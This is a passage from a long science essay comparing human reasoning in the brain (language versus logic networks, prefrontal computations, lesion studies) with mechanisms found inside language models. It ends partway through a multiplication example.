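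The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Alexander Luria, who visited villages in Uzbekistan in the early 1930s. He told farmers that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that a certain place is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Farmers who had never been to school often replied that they had not been there and could not say. People with even a little schooling usually answered. This suggests that schools teach people to accept a premise for the sake of argument and ignore everything else they know. The unschooled farmers did better when the premises concerned things they knew from their own lives, so their replies about the bears do not show that they couldn't draw inferences.

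If much of reasoning is technique, a good deal of it is written down. To multiply 47 by 36, a schoolchild writes 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then adds them to get 1,692. She writes down the partial results because she could not easily keep them in her head. A language model that writes out the same lines uses the same technique, and nothing inside it has to resemble her prefrontal cortex. This could explain why models improved so much at reasoning without anyone designing a prefrontal module.

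But a learner must be capable of following these techniques, and nobody has taught a chimpanzee to do long multiplication. Heyes accepts that genetic evolution gave people more powerful general-purpose learning, memory and self-control. Neuroscientists associate self-control and the ability to hold things in mind with the prefrontal cortex. So even if much of the content of reasoning comes from culture rather than the genome, the frontal lobe still has an important function, and an engineer would need something that performs it.

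### Logic without the language network

If people learn reasoning techniques largely through words, they might also reason in words. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*. They scanned 29 healthy adults while they worked on logic problems, and gave similar problems to two men with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

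After the usual comparison of sentences with nonwords to locate each person's language network, the people in the scanner did one or more of three logic tasks, with 17 to 23 people completing each:

- **Finding a rule.** A list of numbers turned into another list, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and people had to predict what would happen to a new list. The rule here might be to copy the last number to the front, or to copy the largest one, and a list such as 8, 6, 3 would tell these apart. After eight problems, the researchers revealed the rule and people applied it to two more lists. The comparison between the two stages picks out the work of discovering the rule.
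- **Judging syllogisms.** The easier ones ran forwards: if a box is heavy then it is not red, and this box is heavy, so it is not red. The harder ones ran backwards: this box is red, so it is not heavy. Both kinds take about the same amount of reading. Half of the syllogisms used nonwords, as in "If the tep is ag".
- **Spotting the odd one out.** People chose which of four patterns did not belong. The hard sets required them to work out a relation between the patterns, while they could solve the easy sets by looking for a shape that was different.

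Reading sentences raised the signal from the language areas by 1.55 percentage points more than reading nonwords did. The logic comparisons produced much smaller differences:

| Comparison | Difference in the language areas (percentage points) | Multiple-demand network |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a rule against applying it | 0.26 | Clearly more active |
| Harder against easier syllogisms | −0.04 | No reliable difference |
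| Harder against easier patterns | 0.15 | Clearly more active |

Only the first difference in the language areas was statistically reliable. Even when people were searching for a rule, these areas were no more active than when people were reading nonwords.

The syllogisms activated the language areas strongly, as expected for anything written in sentences, but the activity didn't increase when the logic got harder. It was also no higher for real words than for nonwords, although ordinary sentences normally produce a stronger response than nonsense ones. Kean and colleagues speculate that people treated all the words as variables, so "tep" served as well as "block". The language network would then work out how each sentence relates its terms and pass that structure to another system, which draws the conclusion.

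The two men with aphasia had extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. Both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar, and they had trouble telling who did what in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet G.S. worked out 39 of 40 number rules, and S.A. worked out 19 of 25. Neither result differed reliably from those of 40 healthy people of similar age. On a standard matrix test, in which they chose the missing piece of a pattern, they scored 26 and 25 out of 30, well above the average for their ages.

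Two patients is a small sample, but people with such severe language loss are rare, and one clear case can show that reasoning is possible without a given ability. A more serious gap is that neither man tried the syllogisms, because neither could have read them. The matrix test involves some deduction, but it also requires the person to infer the rule. Other brain areas could have taken over from the damaged ones, since S.A. had lived with his injury for more than 30 years. But if they had taken over language as a whole, his grammar should have recovered too.

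Earlier work seems to suggest that reasoning does use the language network. In some patient groups, people with worse aphasia also do worse on reasoning tests. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas together, whether or not they do the same job. In other experiments, people reason less well while repeating words or syllables. But repeating syllables mainly occupies areas that control speech, and an equally demanding task without words might interfere just as much. Many of these studies did not include a suitable task without words for comparison. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning might use the language network too briefly for their scanner to detect.

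### The separation in the other direction

The result agrees with a larger body of work, including the earlier scans in which the language areas barely responded to arithmetic or computer code. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes perceptual and motor areas that handle the sounds, letters and movements of speech and writing, and a language network that handles meaning. Separate systems for knowledge and reasoning sometimes become active when people talk or read, but none of them is specific to language.

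The multiple-demand network is also not involved in most language processing. In Ohio State University's *Children use the same brain network as adults for tough problems*, the network became active in both children and adults when they remembered the positions of blue squares on a series of grids, but not when they listened to meaningful sentences. The network is therefore separate from language processing even in children who are still developing their language skills.

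These findings are strong evidence against the idea that people reason by silently talking to themselves, but weaker evidence against the cultural account. A learner driver follows her instructor's words at first, and years later she drives without using words. Reasoning techniques could also start as spoken or written instructions and later rely on brain areas that have little to do with language.

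### More than one reasoning system

The scans show that logic and language use different brain areas, but they don't show a single area that handles all logic. The multiple-demand network did not respond when the syllogisms got harder, but a whole-brain search found other frontal and parietal areas that did. Kean and colleagues also cite evidence that people have separate systems for reasoning about physical objects and about other people's minds.

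The most direct challenge to the view comes from *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, a preprint based on detailed scans of individual people. It describes a set of frontal areas that respond to deduction, rule-finding, matrix puzzles, multiplication and division. These areas are distinct from the language network, the systems for physical and social reasoning, and the multiple-demand network, which has been the leading candidate for the basis of fluid intelligence. The preprint suggests that the frontal areas may be a specifically human adaptation.

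If the finding holds up, the frontal lobe contains something that deserves to be called a reasoning circuit, and it lies outside the multiple-demand network, which is where most researchers have looked for one. But an area can be specialised in adults without having evolved for that purpose. The reading area is highly specialised, and writing is too recent for evolution to have shaped that area for reading. People learn multiplication and division at school, so schooling may have partly shaped a network that responds to them. Scanning adults who never went to school, or the same children before and after they learn arithmetic, would help to separate the effects of evolution and schooling.

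Studies of brain damage suggest that different kinds of reasoning share some machinery. Mole and colleagues mapped which injuries went with low scores on their analogy and deduction tests and on Raven's matrices. For all three, these injuries were mainly in the right frontal lobe. Analogy depended most on its middle and lower parts, deduction on a more spread-out set of areas further forward, and Raven's matrices on a still larger set. In the same patients, the Stroop task and a test of listing words that begin with S depended on the left frontal lobe, so the overlap is not explained by the right frontal lobe being needed for every hard task.

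This seems to conflict with the scans, in which deduction and rule-finding used different areas, but the two teams tested different kinds of deduction. Mole and colleagues used comparisons, such as who was braver than whom, while Kean and colleagues used "if ... then" statements. Mole and colleagues review an earlier proposal by Prado and colleagues that comparisons rely on right frontal and parietal areas, "if ... then" statements on an area at the back of the left frontal lobe, and statements of the form "all As are Bs" on other left-sided structures. If something like this is true, deduction itself involves several abilities.

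Smaller lesion studies have implicated other parts of the frontal lobes. Urbanski and colleagues studied 27 patients with frontal lobe damage and traced failures of analogy to the front of the left frontal lobe. Reverberi and colleagues found that damage to the left side or the upper middle of the frontal lobes impaired deduction, but they had only eight patients with damage on the right. The claim that reasoning depends on the frontal lobe is well supported, but researchers have not settled which part matters for which kind of reasoning.

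### Comparing one relation with another

Researchers have looked for what all these tasks have in common, and the leading candidate is relational reasoning. Noticing that two shapes differ in texture means identifying one relation. Analogies and most matrix puzzles also require comparing relations, such as noticing that a second pair of shapes differs in the same way as the first.

For years, many researchers thought that this second step depended on the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, the outer side of the very front of the frontal lobe. *Social and Nonsocial Relational Reasoning in Adolescence and Adulthood* reviews evidence that this area becomes active when people combine relations to solve matrix puzzles, work through analogies or draw logical conclusions. In one study, much the same part of the left rostrolateral prefrontal cortex was active whether people compared patterns or word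 meanings, which suggested that it does the same job for any material.

Evidence from child development seemed to fit the idea of a separate reasoning circuit. Crone, Wendelken and colleagues gave children aged 8 to 12 and young adults matrix problems with no relation to work out, one relation, or two to combine. The children fell furthest behind the adults on the problems with two relations. Their rostrolateral cortex at first responded more to these problems, as the adults' did, but the extra response did not last through the problem.

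Silvia Bunge, who worked on that study, is also part of a team that recently questioned the simplest version of the theory. In *Does anterior lateral prefrontal cortex play a domain-general role in reasoning?*, Vashel, Chen and colleagues (2026) scanned 59 young adults as they compared sights or sounds by where they were or what they were like. One result supports a general role, because in all four versions, comparing relations activated front and rear parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex more than judging a single relation did.

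The detailed patterns of activity were harder to reconcile with the theory, which held that areas further forward represent relations more abstractly, leaving out details such as whether the person saw or heard something. With less to represent, patterns of activity should vary in fewer ways towards the front, but they varied in more. The different tasks did produce more similar patterns when people had to compare relations, so some of the activity is shared across materials. Still, the front of the brain may keep many details available and combine them as each task requires, rather than hold a pure code for "same relation". The work is a conference poster, and a full paper may revise these findings.

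Comparisons between species suggest a gradual change. *Evolutionary and developmental changes in the lateral frontoparietal network* (2014) reviews evidence that many animals can represent a relation between two things, but humans are far better at comparing relations. It links improvements in reasoning during childhood to stronger communication between the frontal and parietal areas involved. It concludes that fairly small anatomical changes to these areas and their connections led to large changes in ability as children grow and as humans evolved.

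Those connections also tie the frontal lobe to perception. *The prefrontal cortex* argues that the region's function can't be understood apart from the areas that supply it. Its upper side receives much of its input from the parietal lobe, and its lower side from the part of the temporal lobe that recognises objects. The review suggests studying each of these frontal areas and its source as a unit. *Neuroplasticity enables bio-cultural feedback in Paleolithic stone-tool making* reports that the routes between the frontal and parietal lobes are better developed in chimpanzees than in macaques, and more pronounced still in humans. These routes help with the spatial side of using tools. The paper connects brain changes with the spread of toolmaking techniques, so culture and anatomy may have shaped each other.

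### How far the view survives

The evidence rules out the strongest form of the view, that reasoning consists entirely of other abilities. A man who cannot follow a simple sentence can still work out an abstract rule, and frontal lobe damage can impair people's ability to reason by analogy while leaving them able to match things by appearance. Reasoning needs some circuits that language does not need. These circuits probably form several systems, so the phrase "the reasoning circuit" is still misleading.

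None of this shows that a person could have learned to reason without language or perception. G.S. and S.A. had decades of normal language before their injuries. Kean and colleagues say that their study does not address how people learn to reason in childhood, and they accept that language can help people learn abstract relations. Studies of young children conflict on whether reasoning can develop before language. A child who knows that a toy is in one of two boxes, and sees that the first is empty, should look in the second. Some researchers report signs of this inference before children can talk, while others find that children fail simple versions of the task as late as two and a half. The failures might mean that the inference depends on language, or only that young children find the task hard for other reasons.

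It is also unclear how much perception contributes to reasoning in adults. *Meta-analysis: how does posterior parietal cortex contribute to reasoning?* describes one theory in which people apply formal rules to sentence-like statements, and another in which they form something like a picture of the situation and use it to find the answer. The scans count against the first theory if the statements are in ordinary language. If the second theory is right, people still use spatial and perceptual representations to work out that Lucy is braver than Rebecca, and Narayanan would be right about people even though language and logic are separable.

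The brain's separation of language and logic gives engineers little guidance on how to divide up a machine. A reasoning model uses the same connections for prose and proofs. Kean and colleagues cite language models that struggled with formal logic but did much better when they translated the problem for a separate theorem-proving program, an arrangement similar to the brain's. Reasoning models have since learned to do much of this work without a separate program. Kean and colleagues leave open whether the brain separates language and logic because the two tasks require it or because it happened to evolve that way, and they propose training artificial networks to find out. If networks trained on both tasks kept developing separate parts for each, that would suggest the tasks themselves favour separation.

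## What the prefrontal cortex computes, and whether artificial networks do the same

Scans and lesion studies show which brain areas people need for reasoning, but not what those areas compute. Neuroscientists have proposed several answers that are precise enough to program. Four of them fit together fairly well because each addresses a different part of using a rule: holding it in mind, applying it to new things, combining it with the current situation, and learning it.

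### Holding a memory behind a gate

Working memory, the ability to keep information in mind for a few seconds, has to ignore most of what arrives and still take in the few things that matter. Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank proposed in 2006 that the brain manages this with gates. In their model the prefrontal cortex holds the memory and the basal ganglia open or close the gate to it. A simplified version of the update is:

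m(t) = g·x(t) + (1 − g)·m(t − 1)

Here x(t) is the current input, m(t) is the memory after that input, and g is the gate. When g is 1, the input replaces the memory, and when g is 0, the memory stays the same.

O'Reilly and Frank tested their model on a stream of digits and letters. The correct response is to press a button for any X that follows an A if the last digit was 1, or for any Y that follows a B if it was 2. The model has to remember the last digit while letters go by, because an A followed by an X requires a press after a 1 but not after a 2. The table codes 1, 2, A and X as the numbers 1 to 4 and starts the memory at 0.

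| Symbol | x | g | Memory with a working gate | Memory if g is always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 |
| X | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.44 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.72 |
| X | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.36 |

With a working gate, the memory holds a 1 at the first X and a 2 at the second, which is enough to tell the two cases apart. A gate that is always half open blends its inputs together. A second gated memory can hold the previous letter. The model learns which symbols matter and when to open each gate from a signal like dopamine, which rises when a result is better than expected and falls when it is worse.

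Engineers already had gates like these. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber built them into a network called long short-term memory in 1997, and a simpler design from 2014 updates its memory with almost the same equation. The networks that failed Lake and Baroni's "jump twice" test included gated ones, so a gate is not enough for reasoning. It may not be necessary either, because a transformer keeps a record of every earlier word in its context and uses attention to retrieve the relevant ones, without selecting in advance what to store.

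### Neurons that signal a rule

In 2001 Jonathan Wallis, Kathleen Anderson and Earl Miller reported recordings of neurons in monkeys that had learned two rules. On each trial a monkey saw two pictures in turn. Under the match rule it released a lever if the pictures were the same, and under the nonmatch rule if they differed. A cue early in the trial signalled which rule applied. Each rule had two cues perceived by different senses, such as a tone and a drop of juice, so the researchers could separate a neuron's response to the rule from its response to the cue.

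The monkeys could apply both rules to pictures they had never seen. About 40% of the prefrontal neurons the team recorded fired more under one rule than the other, regardless of the picture and cue. Such a neuron works like a switch that selects which of two instructions a program runs.

Wallis and Miller later also found rule neurons in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements. Rule signals were at least as common there as in the prefrontal cortex, and they appeared earlier. The monkeys had practised the same two rules for a long time, so the recordings don't show how a brain works out a new rule from a few examples, as solving a Raven's matrix requires.

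### Why neurons that respond to combinations help

The monkeys' task can be written as the logical operation exclusive-or. Let *a* be 1 under the nonmatch rule and 0 under the match rule, and let *b* be 1 if the pictures are the same and 0 if they differ. The monkey should release the lever when exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1.

| Rule | Pictures | a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
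| Match | Different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Match | Same | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Nonmatch | Different | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Nonmatch | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Suppose another neuron computes *w*₀ + *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* and triggers a release when the total exceeds a threshold θ. The two "yes" rows require *w*₀ + *w*₂ > θ and *w*₀ + *w*₁ > θ, which add up to 2*w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. The two "no" rows require *w*₀ ≤ θ and *w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ, which add up to 2*w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ 2θ. These sums contradict each other, so no choice of weights works. But if one more neuron fires only when *a* and *b* are both 1, it supplies the product *ab*, and weights of 1, 1 and −2 on *a*, *b* and *ab* give the right answer in every row.

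Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that the prefrontal cortex contains many neurons that respond to combinations in this way, a property they called mixed selectivity. They analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two pictures and then use it in one of two tasks. Many neurons responded to combinations of task and picture in ways that no sum of separate responses could explain. From these responses, a simple reader like the one above could have sorted the combinations into almost any two groups. When the monkeys made mistakes, far fewer of these groupings were possible, although the neurons still carried information about the individual pictures. This is good evidence that the combinations matter to behaviour, but it is a correlation.

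This computation is easy to build. A network with one layer of nonlinear units between input and output can solve the exclusive-or problem, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publicised in 1969. Even units with random connections will produce useful combinations if there are enough of them. But a network that reads a code in which every combination is kept separate has no basis for handling a new one. Rule neurons help with this problem. Silvia Bernardi and colleagues reported in 2020 that the monkey prefrontal cortex and hippocampus separate many combinations while keeping the arrangement regular enough to generalise.

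### Learning how to learn

In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. After a few trials he replaced them with a new pair. The monkeys learned each pair slowly at first, but after hundreds of pairs they had learned how to learn this kind of problem. They guessed on the first trial and were nearly always right from the second, because the first guess showed them which object hid the food.

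Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex acquires such abilities by combining two kinds of learning. Their simulation of Harlow's experiment worked like this:

1. A reward signal that plays the role of dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of a gated network over a great many pairs of objects. At each step the network also receives its own last choice and the reward that followed.
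2. The researchers freeze the connections.
3. The network sees a new pair and picks one object at random.
4. The result enters the network as input and changes its activity, and that activity steers the next choice to the right object.

The network's connections don't change in the fourth step, so the fast learning happens entirely in its activity. Slow training has produced a second learning procedure that nobody programmed. The team's simulations reproduced results from several animal experiments, which makes the theory plausible, but other theories might reproduce the same results.

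Language models do something similar. In 2020, OpenAI researchers described GPT-3 as learning in two loops. Training slowly adjusts the model's connections, and the trained model then picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its connections stay fixed. Of the four proposals about the prefrontal cortex, this one most closely matches what current AI does, and the developers produced this kind of learning by training a model to predict text.

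### Variables inside a language model

Researchers can inspect and alter the inside of a language model to check how it picks up a rule from a few examples. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-70B, which Meta lets anyone download. They gave the model two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third. In the ABA pattern, for instance, a model given "lamp fig lamp" and "oak rug oak" should complete "tin cup" with "tin". The other pattern was ABB, as in "lamp fig fig". The model got 95% right, and it could not rely on which words usually go together because the words were random.

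The researchers proposed that the model solves these problems with three kinds of attention head. Each transformer layer contains many heads, and each head matches queries to keys separately.

- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, compare the words within an example. When the third word repeats the first, they mark it with a label for that role, which the researchers call A.
- *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, continue the sequence of labels. Both earlier examples ended in A, so the next label should be A.
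- *Retrieval heads*, in the late layers, find the word that has the role A in the current example, which is "tin".

This is the variable binding that critics said neural networks lacked. To test the account, the team used pairs of prompts such as these:

| Prompt | Examples | Incomplete example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (ABA) | lamp fig lamp, oak rug oak | tin cup | tin |
| Second (ABB) | fig lamp lamp, rug oak oak | cup tin | tin |

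The team ran the model on the second prompt, recorded the activity of chosen heads, and copied it into a run on the first. Both prompts have the answer "tin", so the copying should have no effect if the heads carried words. If they carried roles, the model should apply the role B to the first prompt and answer "cup". The team measured how far the model's preference moved from the original answer towards the new one. A small set of heads, in the predicted layers and positions, produced the shift. For the retrieval heads, the team kept the rule the same and swapped the two words in the incomplete example.

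Then they switched off heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of them to lower the probability as much.

These experiments are much stronger evidence of a mechanism than a high test score is. But each used only 20 prompts, the copying test included only problems the model had solved, and completing "tin cup" is far easier than solving a Raven's matrix. The labels were also not fully abstract, because the heads' output kept some trace of the particular words. Yang and colleagues think this trace might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

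The findings of Yang and colleagues partly support both sides of the old dispute over symbols. Llama3-70B learned its symbol-like steps, which counts against the claim that engineers must build them in. It also seems to need these steps, which supports the claim that reasoning requires symbols of some kind, at least for this task.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) later examined which conditions produce these steps, using networks trained from scratch on similar sequences. Networks that saw few words and few rules first learned a shortcut based on simple statistics, and developed symbolic mechanisms only with much more training. The outcome did not depend on assumptions built into the architecture, which is evidence against Goyal and Bengio's expectation that deliberate thought would need new ones.

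We don't know whether the brain works this way, because nobody has traced the same three steps through a living prefrontal cortex. Yang and colleagues cite a model of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia by Kriete and colleagues (2013), in which one memory can refer to another, just as a program can store the address of a value instead of the value itself. The retrieval heads do something similar, so the model shows that brain-like parts could perform this step.

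### A workspace in Claude

Goyal and Bengio had hoped to build a shared global workspace into neural networks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that something similar appears in language models without anyone designing it. The paper examines Anthropic's Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At each layer, the model's state at a given word is a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated how a slight change to that state would affect the model's final layer, at that word or any later one, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

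J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the state at layer ℓ and word t. Applying J to a state and then running the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of the words that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging removes words that the state favours only in one particular text. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the state that a few of these word directions can describe. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

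The J-space often contains steps that the model never writes. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has "spider" in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They ran many such interventions:

| What the researchers changed | Result |
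|---|---|
| The unspoken middle step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changed as predicted in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Only the part of a middle step inside the J-space (90 questions) | 61% changed as predicted |
| Only the part outside it | 28%, or 6% when they also held the J-space fixed |
| The same concept under many different questions, such as a country's capital, language or continent | 76 of 192 changed as predicted, or 101 with a swap of double strength |

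Only about 10 to 15% of the model's representation of a middle step lay inside the J-space, but that part had most of the effect on the answer.

Other tasks do not need the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space directions in most of the middle layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions. The frontal patients described earlier had a similarly selective problem with abstract rules.

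The model also kept more of its mathematical ability when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps hold some of what the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

Their method can name only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, which may be one reason many swaps failed, with number words among the least reliable. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "spider" and "legs" could both be present without any sign of which belongs to which. Yang and colleagues studied this kind of binding, and the two findings may describe parts of one system. Yang's symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that others had found to carry a summary of the task in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues note that such heads lie at similar depths to the ones that relay J-space content, but similar depth is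 only weak evidence of a connection.

The researchers work for the company that makes the models, but they released their code so that others can repeat the analysis on open models. Anthropic also published invited reviews in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One came from two neuroscientists who had helped to develop the theory for the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, welcomed the finding as a landmark and listed several differences from the brain:

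- In their theory the workspace has its own neurons, with long fibres, which are densest in the prefrontal, parietal and higher temporal cortex. The J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model.
- Loops between brain areas keep a thought active. A transformer passes information forward through its layers once for each word, although its layers and its own written output can stand in for some of that looping.
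- People can hold perhaps three or four items in working memory, while about 25 word directions are active in the J-space at once. Many of those overlap in meaning, and when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time.
- Information enters the human workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. After the two neuroscientists asked about this, the Anthropic team fed the model blends of two country names. The early layers reflected the blend, and from about two-fifths of the way through the model the activity settled sharply on one country or the other.

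The theory was written to explain which information people are conscious of, and reasoning is only part of what it covers. As evidence about reasoning, the finding suggests that a network can develop one of the functions neuroscientists assign to the prefrontal cortex and the regions it works with, despite a very different anatomy. That supports the possibility of replicating the ability, but it is weaker evidence that the model has matched the brain's mechanism.

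### Comparing networks with brains in vision and language

To test for a shared mechanism more directly, researchers compare activity inside a network with activity inside a brain. They usually show both the same pictures or sentences, find the weighted sum of the network's units that best predicts activity at each recording site, and test it on new material. Because brain recordings are noisy, they often report the result as a share of the variation that any model could predict. If only 60% of a site's variation repeats when the same picture appears again, a network that predicts 30% of the variation scores 50%.

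Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues popularised this approach in 2014 with work on vision. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the ventral visual stream, as two monkeys looked at thousands of images. They had trained a network to recognise objects, without using brain data. Its top layer predicted about 49% of the explainable variation in the recordings, far more than earlier models did, and networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict the recordings better.

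Critics, including Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, object that a network can predict neural activity well while using different features from the brain. In ordinary photographs, for example, things with a cat's shape also have a cat's fur, so a network unit that responds to the fur will closely predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the shape. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture with altered pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly saw a cat, but networks trained on a standard set of photographs mostly answered "elephant".

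In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported even higher scores for language. They compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings, each from at most ten people. The best model, a version of GPT-2, predicted nearly all the explainable variation in responses to sentences. Models better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain responses better, so the team suggested that the brain's language system works by prediction too.

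Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that such scores can easily mislead. Brain activity changes slowly, so two sentences read one after the other produce similar recordings. If researchers randomly split the sentences into a fitting set and a test set, many test sentences will have been read just before or after a sentence in the fitting set. Feghhi and colleagues found that, with this kind of split, a trivial model that encoded only which sentences were close in time beat the language models. When they split the sentences more fairly, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual words explained most of the brain activity that GPT-2 could predict.

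The case that the brain resembles language models because both predict the next word has also weakened. If that were the reason, the layers of a model that predict the next word best should also predict brain activity best. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) tested this in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, using scans of three people who had listened to about 20 hours of podcasts and recordings from electrodes in the brains of nine others. The last layer was always the best at predicting words, but the best layer for predicting brain activity was between 40% and 70% of the way through the model.

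A layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways its activity varies, was a better guide to how well the layer predicted brain activity. Across the layers of six language models, the correlation was 0.88 for the scans and 0.83 for the electrodes. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models and brains resemble each other because both build rich descriptions of meaning. However, two systems could build such descriptions by quite different methods.

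### Comparing networks with brains in reasoning

There is much less evidence for reasoning. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 25 people as they completed sequences of icons. Each sequence followed one of eight patterns, such as ABCDDCBA. Eight open language models did the same problems with words instead of icons. People got 82% right. The three largest models, with about 70 billion connections each, got 75% to 82%, and the other five got less than 40%.

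The researchers then measured how different the activity was for each pair of patterns. Eight patterns make 28 pairs, so this gave 28 numbers for the frontal electrodes and 28 for each model. If brains and models organise the patterns in the same way, pairs that produce very different activity in one should do so in the other. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.25 for brain activity in the moments after a person's eyes landed on an icon, and none was statistically significant. Activity around the button press and between trials gave correlations near or below zero.

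Pinier and colleagues point out that the correlations were positive for all eight models, and reliably higher than for the other two kinds of brain activity. They also note that significance tests can be too strict with so few patterns. But they compared every model with the same averaged human data, so a chance feature of that data could have raised all eight correlations together. Forehead electrodes also pick up eye movements, which the team removed as far as it could, and these electrodes cannot show whether a signal comes from the prefrontal cortex. The result justifies a larger study, but does not yet show that models and brains represent abstract patterns in similar ways.

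| Ability | Work | Brains recorded | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Yamins, DiCarlo and colleagues | 2 monkeys | Share of explainable variation predicted | About 49% |
| Language | Schrimpf and colleagues | Up to 10 people in each data set | Share of explainable variation predicted | Nearly all, for sentences |
| Reasoning | Pinier and colleagues | 25 people | Correlation between two sets of 28 differences | 0.17 to 0.25, not significant |

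The measures differ too much for these numbers to rank the three abilities. High scores in language are also weak evidence about reasoning, because they mostly come from the language network, which contributes little to reasoning. A better comparison would use scans of people's multiple-demand network, taken while they solve the same problems as the models.

### Thinking time and the length of reasoning

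Some researchers compare effort instead of activity. Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote more before answering the problems that took people longer. This held within seven kinds of task and also between them, so the model tended to write more on the kinds that took people longer. The result between kinds conflicts with the puzzle comparison described earlier, where the relationship reversed. Such results probably depend on which kinds of task researchers choose.

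When problems have a fixed logical form, a model might have learned that certain forms are hard and write more whenever one appears. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to avoid this by using abduction, which means choosing the best explanation. In one item, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. People had to decide whether Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or his phone had rung during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but nothing in the form of the problem shows that.

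In Arthur's experiment, 120 people each answered 40 of 160 such items, and eight models answered all 160. Longer items take longer to read, so he removed the effect of length before comparing people's response times with the amount of text the models wrote.

| Model | Correlation with human response times |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
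| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 0.20 |

All eight correlations were statistically reliable. The best model accounted for about 35% of the predictable variation in response times, after allowing for noise in the data. Items that were hard for models were also hard for people, who got 83% right on the items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly but only 48% on those it got wrong. When Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B 25 times with some randomness and averaged the lengths, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55, so a single run may understate the match.

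It is less clear that training a model to reason produces the resemblance. DeepSeek-V3 had no such training and wrote out its steps only because the prompt told it to. The gap between it and DeepSeek-R1 was small enough to be due to chance. The length of the text is also an uncertain measure of effort. Arthur cites work in which models did better on some tasks after writing meaningless filler, so the computation does not always happen in the words. Several critics of de Varda and colleagues, including Ivan Vankov and colleagues, object that such a correlation cannot show that people and models reason in the same way.

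Multiplication shows why they have a point. A person using the usual school method does one small multiplication for each pair of digits. A crude program instead adds the first number repeatedly, using the second number as the count.

| Problem | School method (small multiplications) | Program (additions) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 × 34 | 4 | 34 |
| 123 × 456 | 9 | 456 |

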